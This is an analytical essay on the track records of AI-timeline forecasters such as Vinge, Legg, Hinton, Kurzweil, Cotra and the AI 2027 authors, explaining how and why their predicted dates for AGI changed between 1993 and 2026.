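Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did much to popularise the idea of the Singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay he presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993, he wrote that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon after. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described several possible routes besides AI, including computer networks that "wake up" and direct links between brains and machines.

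Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 held more factual knowledge than any person, but it made mistakes that few adults would make and couldn't take over the work of invention, the ability Vinge thought would end the human era. His deadline was therefore too early. Vinge died in 2024, and his outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

The size of his error depends on how sure he was, and his two sentences allow two readings. If "within thirty years" is taken as a certainty, his Brier score for superhuman intelligence by March 2023 is nearly 1. If "surprised" means that he gave a 5% chance to the years before 2005 and another 5% to those after 2030, with the rest spread evenly between, he gave it a chance of about 68%, and his score is 0.46. That is far better than 1, but worse than the 0.25 that someone who said 50% would get.

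### Legg's unchanged 2028

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, stated probabilities unusually early. He dates his forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 to 2009. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe stopped progress. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023 that he still put the chance at 50% by 2028, and he repeated this on DeepMind's podcast in December 2025.

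At the end of 2011 he also described his forecast on his blog as a log-normal curve, which has a long right-hand tail, with a peak at 2025 and a mean of 2028. Measured from the date of the post, that curve reaches 90% in about 2036, whereas in the interview he had put the 90% point at 2050. The midpoints of the two forecasts are similar, but in the interview he allowed for a longer wait for AGI if things went badly.

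In the same post, Legg made a nearer prediction that has already come due. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, could caption images, chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It couldn't hear and wasn't very good at new problems, but even if it counts as a proto-AGI, Legg's prediction was at least two years too early. Research did move in roughly the direction he expected.

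The event he is forecasting may have become easier to achieve as the date approached. In December 2025 he applied his 50% estimate to what he calls *minimal AGI*, an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking we typically expect of people. He distinguished this from a later system that could match the most exceptional human achievements. The 2011 question was about "human-level" intelligence, which could mean either. A forecaster can keep the same year by switching to an easier event, even unintentionally.

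### Hinton's sudden change

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks that helped make today's AI systems possible. In May 2023, as he left Google, he told the *New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

Hinton said he changed his mind partly because GPT-4 seemed to hold far more knowledge than any one person, with many fewer connections than a human brain. This suggested to him that its method of learning might be better than the brain's. He also noted that thousands of identical copies of a digital system can each learn something different and share it, whereas people have to teach one another slowly with words. He had been trying to design computers that worked more like brains, and he concluded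 that the digital approach might already be superior.

In August 2025 Hinton told CNN that a reasonable bet was again 5 to 20 years. In about two years, his dates had moved about two years later, from 2028–2043 to 2030–2045. A forecaster who gave the event a constant chance each year would keep giving the same range, but so would someone repeating a convenient phrase. Two loose ranges aren't enough to tell which is true of Hinton.

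His warnings about danger are separate forecasts. In December 2024 he told the BBC that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI leading to human extinction within 30 years. That probability depends on whether people can control advanced AI as well as on when it arrives, so he could raise it without expecting advanced AI any sooner. When he says that governments must act soon, he may mean only that research on control takes a long time, which he could believe even if he thought superhuman AI was 20 years away.

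Hinton's best-known earlier forecast was too bold. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals went on hiring radiologists. He told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only about reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. So in 2016 he expected this narrow use of AI too soon, but he later came to think that he had been expecting general AI much too late.

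### The five records

| Forecaster | Event | First dated statement | Later statements | Predictions already due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Computer passes the Turing test; Singularity | 1990: 2020 to 2070 for the test; 2005: 2045 for the Singularity | 2029 for the test since 1999; 2045 unchanged in 2024 | For 2009, 86% right by his own marking and 30% to 42% by volunteers'; for 2019, 24% |
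| Vinge | Superhuman intelligence | 1993: within thirty years, and surprising before 2005 or after 2030 | Died in 2024 | Thirty-year deadline missed |
| Legg | Human-level AI, later "minimal AGI" | 2011: 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | 2023 and 2025: 50% by 2028 | Proto-AGI expected by 2019, at least two years early |
| Brooks | Robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does | 2018: not before 2050 | 2026: unchanged | Mostly right by his own marking; too early on conversational agents, arguably too late on driverless taxis |
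| Hinton | AI smarter than people | Before 2023: 30 to 50 years away or more | 2023 and 2025: 5 to 20 years away | Too early on radiology |

### What an unchanged date can mean

Legg's figures show how much evidence for earlier AGI his constant date implies. A log-normal curve fits the three points he gave in 2011 almost exactly, and it gives AGI about a 30% chance of arriving by 2023. If he had learned only that AGI hadn't arrived by then, his median should have moved from 2028 to about 2033, and his chance of AGI by 2028 should have fallen from 50% to 28%. By the end of 2025, the median would have been about 2035 and the chance of AGI by 2028 only 19%.

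Since he still said 50% at the end of 2025, he must have seen evidence that is more than four times as likely if AGI arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't. The progress of language models since 2011 could reasonably be evidence that strong. So he may well have updated a good deal, with AI progress raising his estimate almost exactly as much as the years without AGI lowered it.

It would still be a striking coincidence for the two to balance so well each time he spoke. He had also resolved none of his doubt with about three years left, according to the test that compares movement with the fall in uncertainty. That can happen if the decisive evidence comes late, but we would also see it if he had grown attached to the number. If he had written down his probabilities for several fixed years every January, it would have been easier to tell these explanations apart.

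Kurzweil's unchanged forecast of 2029 is harder to assess because he never published probabilities for different years. Like Ben with his bell curve, he may have put almost no probability on the years before his date. But he derived the date from a general theory of exponential progress, which he also used to make his predictions for 2019, and most of those failed. The failures should have made him less confident in the theory, and therefore in 2029, unless better evidence about AI made up for them.

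He does move a date when the deadline arrives and the prediction hasn't come true, as he did with life expectancy. The deadline for human-level AI hasn't arrived, so he hasn't yet had to move it. ESPAI's dates have meanwhile moved towards his, which makes his forecast look better than it did in 1999, but other people's forecasts can't confirm it.

If human-level AI arrives in 2029, as Ray Kurzweil predicts, his reasons will still matter. He correctly expected neural networks to be in wide use by 2019, but he also wrongly expected computer circuits made of carbon nanotubes to be. A forecaster who gets the year right for partly mistaken reasons deserves less trust on later dates, such as 2045.

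### What a sudden change can mean

Hinton's revision was large even when expressed as a probability. Suppose he raised the chance of AI smarter than people within 20 years from 10% to 70%. By Bayes' rule, the evidence would have to be 21 times as likely if such AI was coming within 20 years as if it wasn't. That is a lot to get from one model, so the revision is more believable if he was also reconsidering older evidence, such as GPT-3, which had been available since 2020, and the already known ability of digital systems to share what they learn.

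Forecasters who suddenly change their views are therefore often admitting, in part, that their earlier forecast was wrong when they made it. This isn't a reason to reject the new forecast, but the change itself proves little about the new date. A person who had good information and was still wrong by decades, by his own account, could be badly wrong again. Hinton acknowledged this when he said he had little confidence in his new range.

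The size of the change may also have made people listen more than the evidence deserved, because a famous sceptic who changes his mind seems to have overcome a bias. If GPT-4 persuaded Hinton and a hundred other researchers at about the same time, their changes of mind are mostly a single piece of evidence. Listeners who had already taken GPT-4 into account should change their view only to the extent that Hinton's expertise lets him understand it better than they do.

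### Does fame select the people who are right?

Luu tried to avoid choosing forecasters by their success, so he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Every one had a poor record. Kurzweil's 7% accuracy was typical of those whose predictions were specific enough to score; the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Some others had made claims too vague or too far in the future to score. Futurists seem to become famous for vivid predictions, and Luu found that the famous ones rarely examined their past errors.

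Luu had to rely on memory to find better forecasters. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, largely by betting against other people's rash claims. Luu warns that this method could bias the comparison, since people are more likely to remember a forecaster who turned out to be right. He noticed that the accurate forecasters knew their subjects in depth and learned from their mistakes, while the inaccurate ones applied a few big ideas to everything. This agrees with Tetlock's findings about foxes and hedgehogs, but Luu's comparison can't independently establish the pattern because he chose the accurate group from memory.

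The same bias could easily affect whom people admire after AGI arrives. Imagine 1,000 people who each pick a year at random between 2000 and 2049. If AGI arrives in that period, about 20 of them will have named the right year by luck, and about 60 will have been within a year of it. Journalists will interview some of those 60 rather than the other 940.

In 2009 Legg's date was 19 years away, and a wait of about two decades is common in the MIRI dataset. If many people guess "about 20 years" at different times, some of them will be right by chance. Unlike most of them, Legg gave probabilities and kept his date instead of saying "about 20 years" again in 2019. Both make his forecast easier to test, and if he were right in 2028, it would count for more than a correct forecast from someone who had named a new year every decade.

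Even so, it would be one success by one person. A fairer test would start with everyone who predicted a date before the outcome was known. The MIRI dataset could serve as such a list because it contains predictions gathered by 2012, though it is probably biased towards bold views. Researchers could then check whether the people whose dates were nearly right had also done better on earlier predictions or had just been lucky.

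## Why have forecasters who publish detailed models moved their dates since 2020?

Forecasters who publish detailed models have moved their dates partly because AI progressed faster than they expected. They have also corrected mistakes, changed the event they were forecasting, and changed their minds about how much to trust their own calculations. Between 2020 and 2022, Ajeya Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, mainly because she decided that a less capable system would be enough. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later, largely because they had corrected their models. In April 2026, they moved them earlier again, largely because the length of the programming tasks AI systems could handle was growing faster than they had expected.

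New evidence can move a forecast that was reasonable when it was made, whereas correcting a mistake means that the old date was never justified. If a forecaster switches to predicting an easier milestone, the date moves even though her view of AI hasn't changed. Changes of judgement are the hardest to assess, because nobody else can check the forecaster's impression.

### Cotra's comparison with the brain

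Cotra posted a draft report on *biological anchors* in September 2020, when she worked at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when a developer could afford it.

Nobody knew how much computation the training would need, so she based several guesses on biology. They ranged from the total computation of one growing brain to that of all animal evolution, both of which Davidson also uses. She gave most weight to the guesses in between, for which she assumed a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. She estimated how much data this network would need from *scaling laws*, the measured relationships between a network's size, its training data and its performance.

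The amount of training also depended on the *effective horizon length*, roughly how long a network has to act before it gets useful feedback. A network learning to predict the next word gets feedback after about a second's worth of text, but one learning to run a research project might wait months. All else equal, a horizon 1,000 times as long needs 1,000 times as much computation. Cotra's guesses for the horizon ran from seconds to years. METR's time horizon is different, because it measures the tasks a finished model can complete.

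To estimate when developers could afford the training, she projected how much a company would spend on its largest training run, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for the same result. She multiplied these together to get the growth in *effective computation*. Each guess about how much computation training would require then implied a date. She weighted the guesses by how plausible she found them, which gave a median of about 2050.

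### From 2050 to 2040

Two years later, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave much earlier dates.

| Chance that transformative AI has arrived | Year in her 2020 forecast | Year in her 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 |

Cotra's probability that transformative AI will arrive by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. By Bayes' rule, this requires evidence about three times as likely if it arrives by then as if it doesn't. Cotra did this calculation herself, but she counted the results of further thought as evidence, as well as new observations. Most of her reasons came from further thought.

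| Reason for an earlier date | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| AI that automates AI research would be enough to transform society | Definition |
| Such an AI might not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do | Judgement |
| The model should include a scaled-up language model as a separate possibility | Corrected model |
| Profits from AI, and AI itself, could speed up research | Corrected model |
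| A dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed | Corrected model |
| Larger models kept improving, and some benchmark scores rose surprisingly fast | New evidence |

The first reason was the most important. In 2020 Cotra had imagined a system that could do almost any remote worker's job, especially in science. By 2022 she thought a system that could automate most machine-learning research would be enough. If people would need ten years to get from that system to an AI scientist, and the system made research ten times as fast, it would take only one year. She was still forecasting transformative AI, but she was now estimating what it would take to build an easier system. One reader objected that a shortage of computation might limit research more than a shortage of researchers, in which case automating the researchers would help much less.

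The mistake about prices mattered less than its size suggests. In Cotra's model, effective computation was growing by a factor of about 3.6 a year in the early 2020s, so developers would make up a tenfold difference in less than two years.

She also had some weaker reasons for a later date, such as a 2022 study that had found that large networks need more training data than her scaling law implied. Readers noticed that her new probabilities didn't form a smooth curve. She gave 10% to the years up to 2026, 5% to the next four years, and 20% to the six years after that. She had warned that the numbers were volatile, and she seems to have considered some years more carefully than others.

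### The growth rate Cotra underestimated

Cotra's largest error was probably her assumption that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, a figure she didn't directly correct in 2022. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander compares this with Epoch AI's estimate of 3.0 times a year. At Epoch's rate, training becomes 243 times as efficient in five years, which would take about 21 years at Cotra's rate.

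Her main source was a 2020 study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, with 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate, with a halving time of about two and a half years. She reasoned that researchers had been working directly on that benchmark, while a transformative AI would need progress on several problems at once. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. Some of this evidence was available by the time of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, where a reader commented that newer data suggested efficiency was doubling every year and asked whether Cotra still used the slower rate.

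Cotra expected the three trends together to increase effective computation 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's figures imply 10.7-fold. If AGI needed a million times as much effective computation as GPT-3, developers would reach it in about 11 years at Cotra's rate and six at Epoch AI's. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between the two rates on a logarithmic scale. Alexander reports that John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which extends Cotra's, and its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

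Researchers have measured the growth rate, so it is reasonable to call Cotra's figure for it a mistake, but it is too early to say the same of her date. Alexander thinks that 2050 is no longer plausible, but in 2026 LEAP's experts gave the same year for a demanding kind of AGI. The 2030 date also depends on an untested estimate of how much computation AGI needs. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that this estimate was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. In the article that this essay criticises, Alexander had argued that her highest and lowest guesses roughly cancel out, so using only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the result.

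Another critic, in a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that in 2022 Cotra found about five reasons for earlier dates without simply raising the rate of algorithmic progress. The critic suspected that social pressure had influenced her but couldn't show it. Cotra had raised the possibility herself. Most of her friends expected AI soon, and an early date made her choice of career look better. But a large revision would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable, so she also had a reason to revise too little. A model with many adjustable numbers doesn't remove such pressures, because its designer still decides which numbers to reconsider.

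### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra's latest forecasts are mostly about particular abilities rather than a date for transformative AI. On 14 January 2026, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that there was a 10% chance AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. By this she meant that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She gave a 5% chance to AI that outperforms the best human expert in every field, and 2.5% to AI that could maintain and expand its own infrastructure if all humans died.

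Cotra also expected the longest 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by December, up from about five hours at the time, and gave an 80% chance that it would be at least 15 hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Of the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

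This was a response to new evidence, but her probability for automated research hardly changed. Other forecasters had told her that 10% seemed a bit high, and after Opus 4.6 she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that 10% seemed about right again. She still thought research required judgement and creativity that AI systems lacked, and that full automation was much more likely in the next three to five years than in 2026.

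### AI 2027 and the later dates of 2025

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, built partly on Cotra's work. He said in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that he had been looking at her work when he made some of his earlier predictions. In April 2025 he, Lifland and their colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which an AI company develops a *superhuman coder* in March 2027. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. In the story, it speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence follows within the year.

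March 2027 was the date in one plausible story, not the authors' median. The two versions of their forecasting model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might be flawed or leave something out. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* separates the models' results from *all-things-considered* forecasts such as Lifland's 2030. It also includes a history of both men's dates for AGI, which they define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland's medians for AGI were as follows.

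| Date of forecast | Lifland's median for AGI | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2031 | The two versions of the model, with an allowance for their mistakes |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| April 2026 | About a year and a half earlier | Faster growth in time horizons, and impressive coding agents |

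The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, predicted full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor did. It projects the growth of effective computation and estimates how much would be enough to automate programming. In the model, as AI takes over more of the work, research speeds up and effective computation grows faster.

The later dates therefore came largely from corrections to the model, although Kokotajlo also cited slightly slower progress than he had expected. His median had moved to late 2029 by January 2026. The authors had also begun forecasting a slightly easier milestone, the *automated coder*. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An easier milestone should arrive sooner, so a direct comparison of the 2025 and 2026 dates understates how far the authors' views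 moved.

Many other people changed their minds at about the same time. Wiblin (2026), a podcaster, describes a wave of short timelines in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and a swing to even longer timelines than before in the second half of the year. The general mood may have influenced Kokotajlo and Lifland too, but readers can at least compare their published reasons with the changes in their model. In January 2026, AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* of substantial errors in news articles about the new dates, including one in the *Guardian*.

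### The revision of April 2026

By April 2026 both men had moved back towards earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both decided that time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Part of the change came from new evidence. Three recent models, including Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend that began in 2024, and METR's revised set of tasks also showed faster growth. The rest came from a closer analysis of existing results.

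Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The definition of an automated coder stayed the same, but he now judged that meeting it required less ability.

AI Futures Project didn't divide Kokotajlo's revision between these causes, but arithmetic gives a rough idea of the split. The best model in April 2026 had an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. If a year of work is 2,000 hours and the doubling time stays constant, the waits for an 80% horizon of one work year are as follows.

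| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of work | 66 months | 48 months |
| One year of work | 57 months | 42 months |

Together, the two changes shorten the wait by 24 months. Faster growth accounts for 16 to 18 months and the lower requirement for 6 to 9, depending on which change comes first in the calculation. Faster growth therefore probably explains about two-thirds of the revision or more. Kokotajlo's median moved less, by about a year and a half, partly because his model allows the doublings to speed up. If the last few doublings are very quick, it matters even less whether the requirement is one year or three.

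Lifland's revision supports this estimate, because he moved his date about as far as Kokotajlo did but did not lower the requirement. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 to 4.5 months would cut a six-year wait by about 13 months, which is most of the change. He attributed the rest mainly to how well coding agents were doing in practice. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

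Kokotajlo may have counted Opus 4.6 twice, since it both raised his estimate of the growth rate and lowered his requirement. This would be justified if the model was more useful than its measured horizon suggested, but that is an impression others may not share. When an AI Futures Project reader asked why Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates differed, Lifland said the largest difference outside the model was probably intuition. Kokotajlo feels that current progress leads to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels that it will take longer.

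Another forecaster, replying to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), first gave a median of early 2031 for the full automation of AI research, which placed him between the two men. He moved to somewhat later dates after thinking about it more carefully, though nothing had happened in the meantime to change his views, and said they weren't very stable.

### A new model in August 2026

A reader of AI Futures Project's work objected that software engineering involves much more than completing separate coding tasks, so results on such tasks may be a poor guide to when AI will take it over. The project accepted much of this in its August 2026 update. It acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree about how much the horizon's growth will speed up, and different assumptions about this can move the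 forecast date a long way.

They therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they trust most, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If the uplift is *u* today and an automated coder corresponds to *U*, and if uplift minus 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait in months is

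d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. These estimates imply a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts the date around May 2028. Raising the final uplift from 20 to 32 would add less than four months, so the exact definition of success matters little. Today's uplift matters more, since the wait would be 33 months if it were 1.2 and 13 months if it were 4.

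Both of those values have some support. A METR study found an uplift of about 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the average estimate of uplift was 4. Seven months earlier it had been 1.25, so uplift minus 1 had grown twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Adjusting for an unusually strong new model lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because he respected colleagues who felt progress was slower. The new method is closer to real engineering work, but it replaces a measured horizon with employees' opinions of how much faster they work.

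In August, the overall medians moved only slightly earlier, but the authors felt more confident in them. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. He and his colleagues had tried not to look at the results while choosing their estimates, but they acknowledged that they might still have chosen numbers that fitted their existing views. The agreement is weaker evidence because the same person supplied the inputs to all three methods.

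The authors still adjusted the model's results when making their own forecasts. Brendan Halstead, who joined the update as a third forecaster, got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and gave 60% and 80% instead. Lifland set his dates later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He had made a larger adjustment of this kind in 2025 and later thought his date had been better than the model's.

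From August, they also made clear that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier updates hadn't specified whether the dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing it down. Someone who expects a long pause could accept every number in the model and still predict a much later actual date.

One reader asked whether another year of data should make the authors more certain. AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, as probability theory requires, but that their uncertainty could grow if progress slowed, because their probability would then be spread over many later years.

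### Comparing events with the story

The authors also adjust their dates by comparing the speed of real events with the speed in the *AI 2027* story. If a measure takes 12 months to make the progress it makes in six months of the story, its pace is 50%. In early 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the overall pace at about 65%.

The estimated pace depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within categories first and then across them, which gave 58% to 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, a bigger change than most of the year's news could have made. The authors' choice was still sensible, because computing power is a weaker guide to the date than what AI systems can do with it.

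At 65% of the story's pace, the acceleration from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Stretching the story assumes that later stages will be delayed in the same proportion as earlier ones. But an unexpected obstacle to automating research might stop the acceleration altogether without having affected progress in 2025.

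By August 2026 the authors estimated a pace of 70% to 90%. They had removed some of the older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, so this estimate doesn't necessarily mean AI had sped up. They expected an automated coder in mid-2027 if the pace stayed at 75%, and in early 2028 if it was 60%.

They judged most of the story's descriptions of 2025 to be roughly right, including its prediction that AI agents would be unreliable but useful to programmers. They also recorded some errors. The story gave one American company a lead of three to nine months, but the leading companies were at most two months apart. In August they added that China hadn't merged its AI projects, which the story had predicted for mid-2026, and that companies' security was worse than expected.

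This self-assessment is more open than Kurzweil's because the authors publish the numerical results and explain how other choices would change them. But they still decide which predictions to drop and what counts as "broadly accurate". Some parts of the story are also very hard to grade. A commenter pointed out that nobody can easily check whether an AI shares its developers' goals until something goes wrong.

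Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential models of this kind by challenging their assumptions, varying their inputs and comparing their predictions with events. A simpler model by Thomas Kwa of METR predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. It helps test whether the AI Futures Model needs its complicated parts, but it doesn't independently confirm that model's results, since METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes it as a simplified version of the same model.

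### A group that moved less

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, worked on the original forecasts for *AI 2027* and gave the latest date among them, a median of 2032 for a superhuman coder. Its forecasters adapted the same models but expected delays from research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates towards 2032 during 2025, then away from it in April 2026. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved the company's date by only one year, to 2031.

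FutureSearch's reasons were also different. It reported the faster growth in time horizons but put much more emphasis on how closely events resembled the story. Anthropic's Mythos model had become skilled at hacking as a side effect of general improvements in programming and reasoning, much as the fictional AI does. Anthropic had also restricted access to the model, and the American government had become involved in disputes with AI developers. FutureSearch still expected the delays it had predicted a year earlier, but was less sure that they would slow development much.

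This was mostly a change of judgement prompted by new evidence, which varies in strength. A model that finds thousands of serious software flaws is directly relevant to whether AI can do an engineer's job. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon makes the story seem more realistic, but it has little bearing on when AI will be able to program, and might even delay that date if it led to more government control. FutureSearch noted that a story is hard to score for accuracy, because nobody can count how many details were right or how close they came.

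FutureSearch's smaller revision doesn't show that it handled the evidence better than Kokotajlo did. FutureSearch didn't publish new model inputs, so readers can't tell how much of the one-year change came from faster technical progress and how much from the story's growing plausibility. Kokotajlo's larger revision is easier to criticise because he stated which numbers he had changed.
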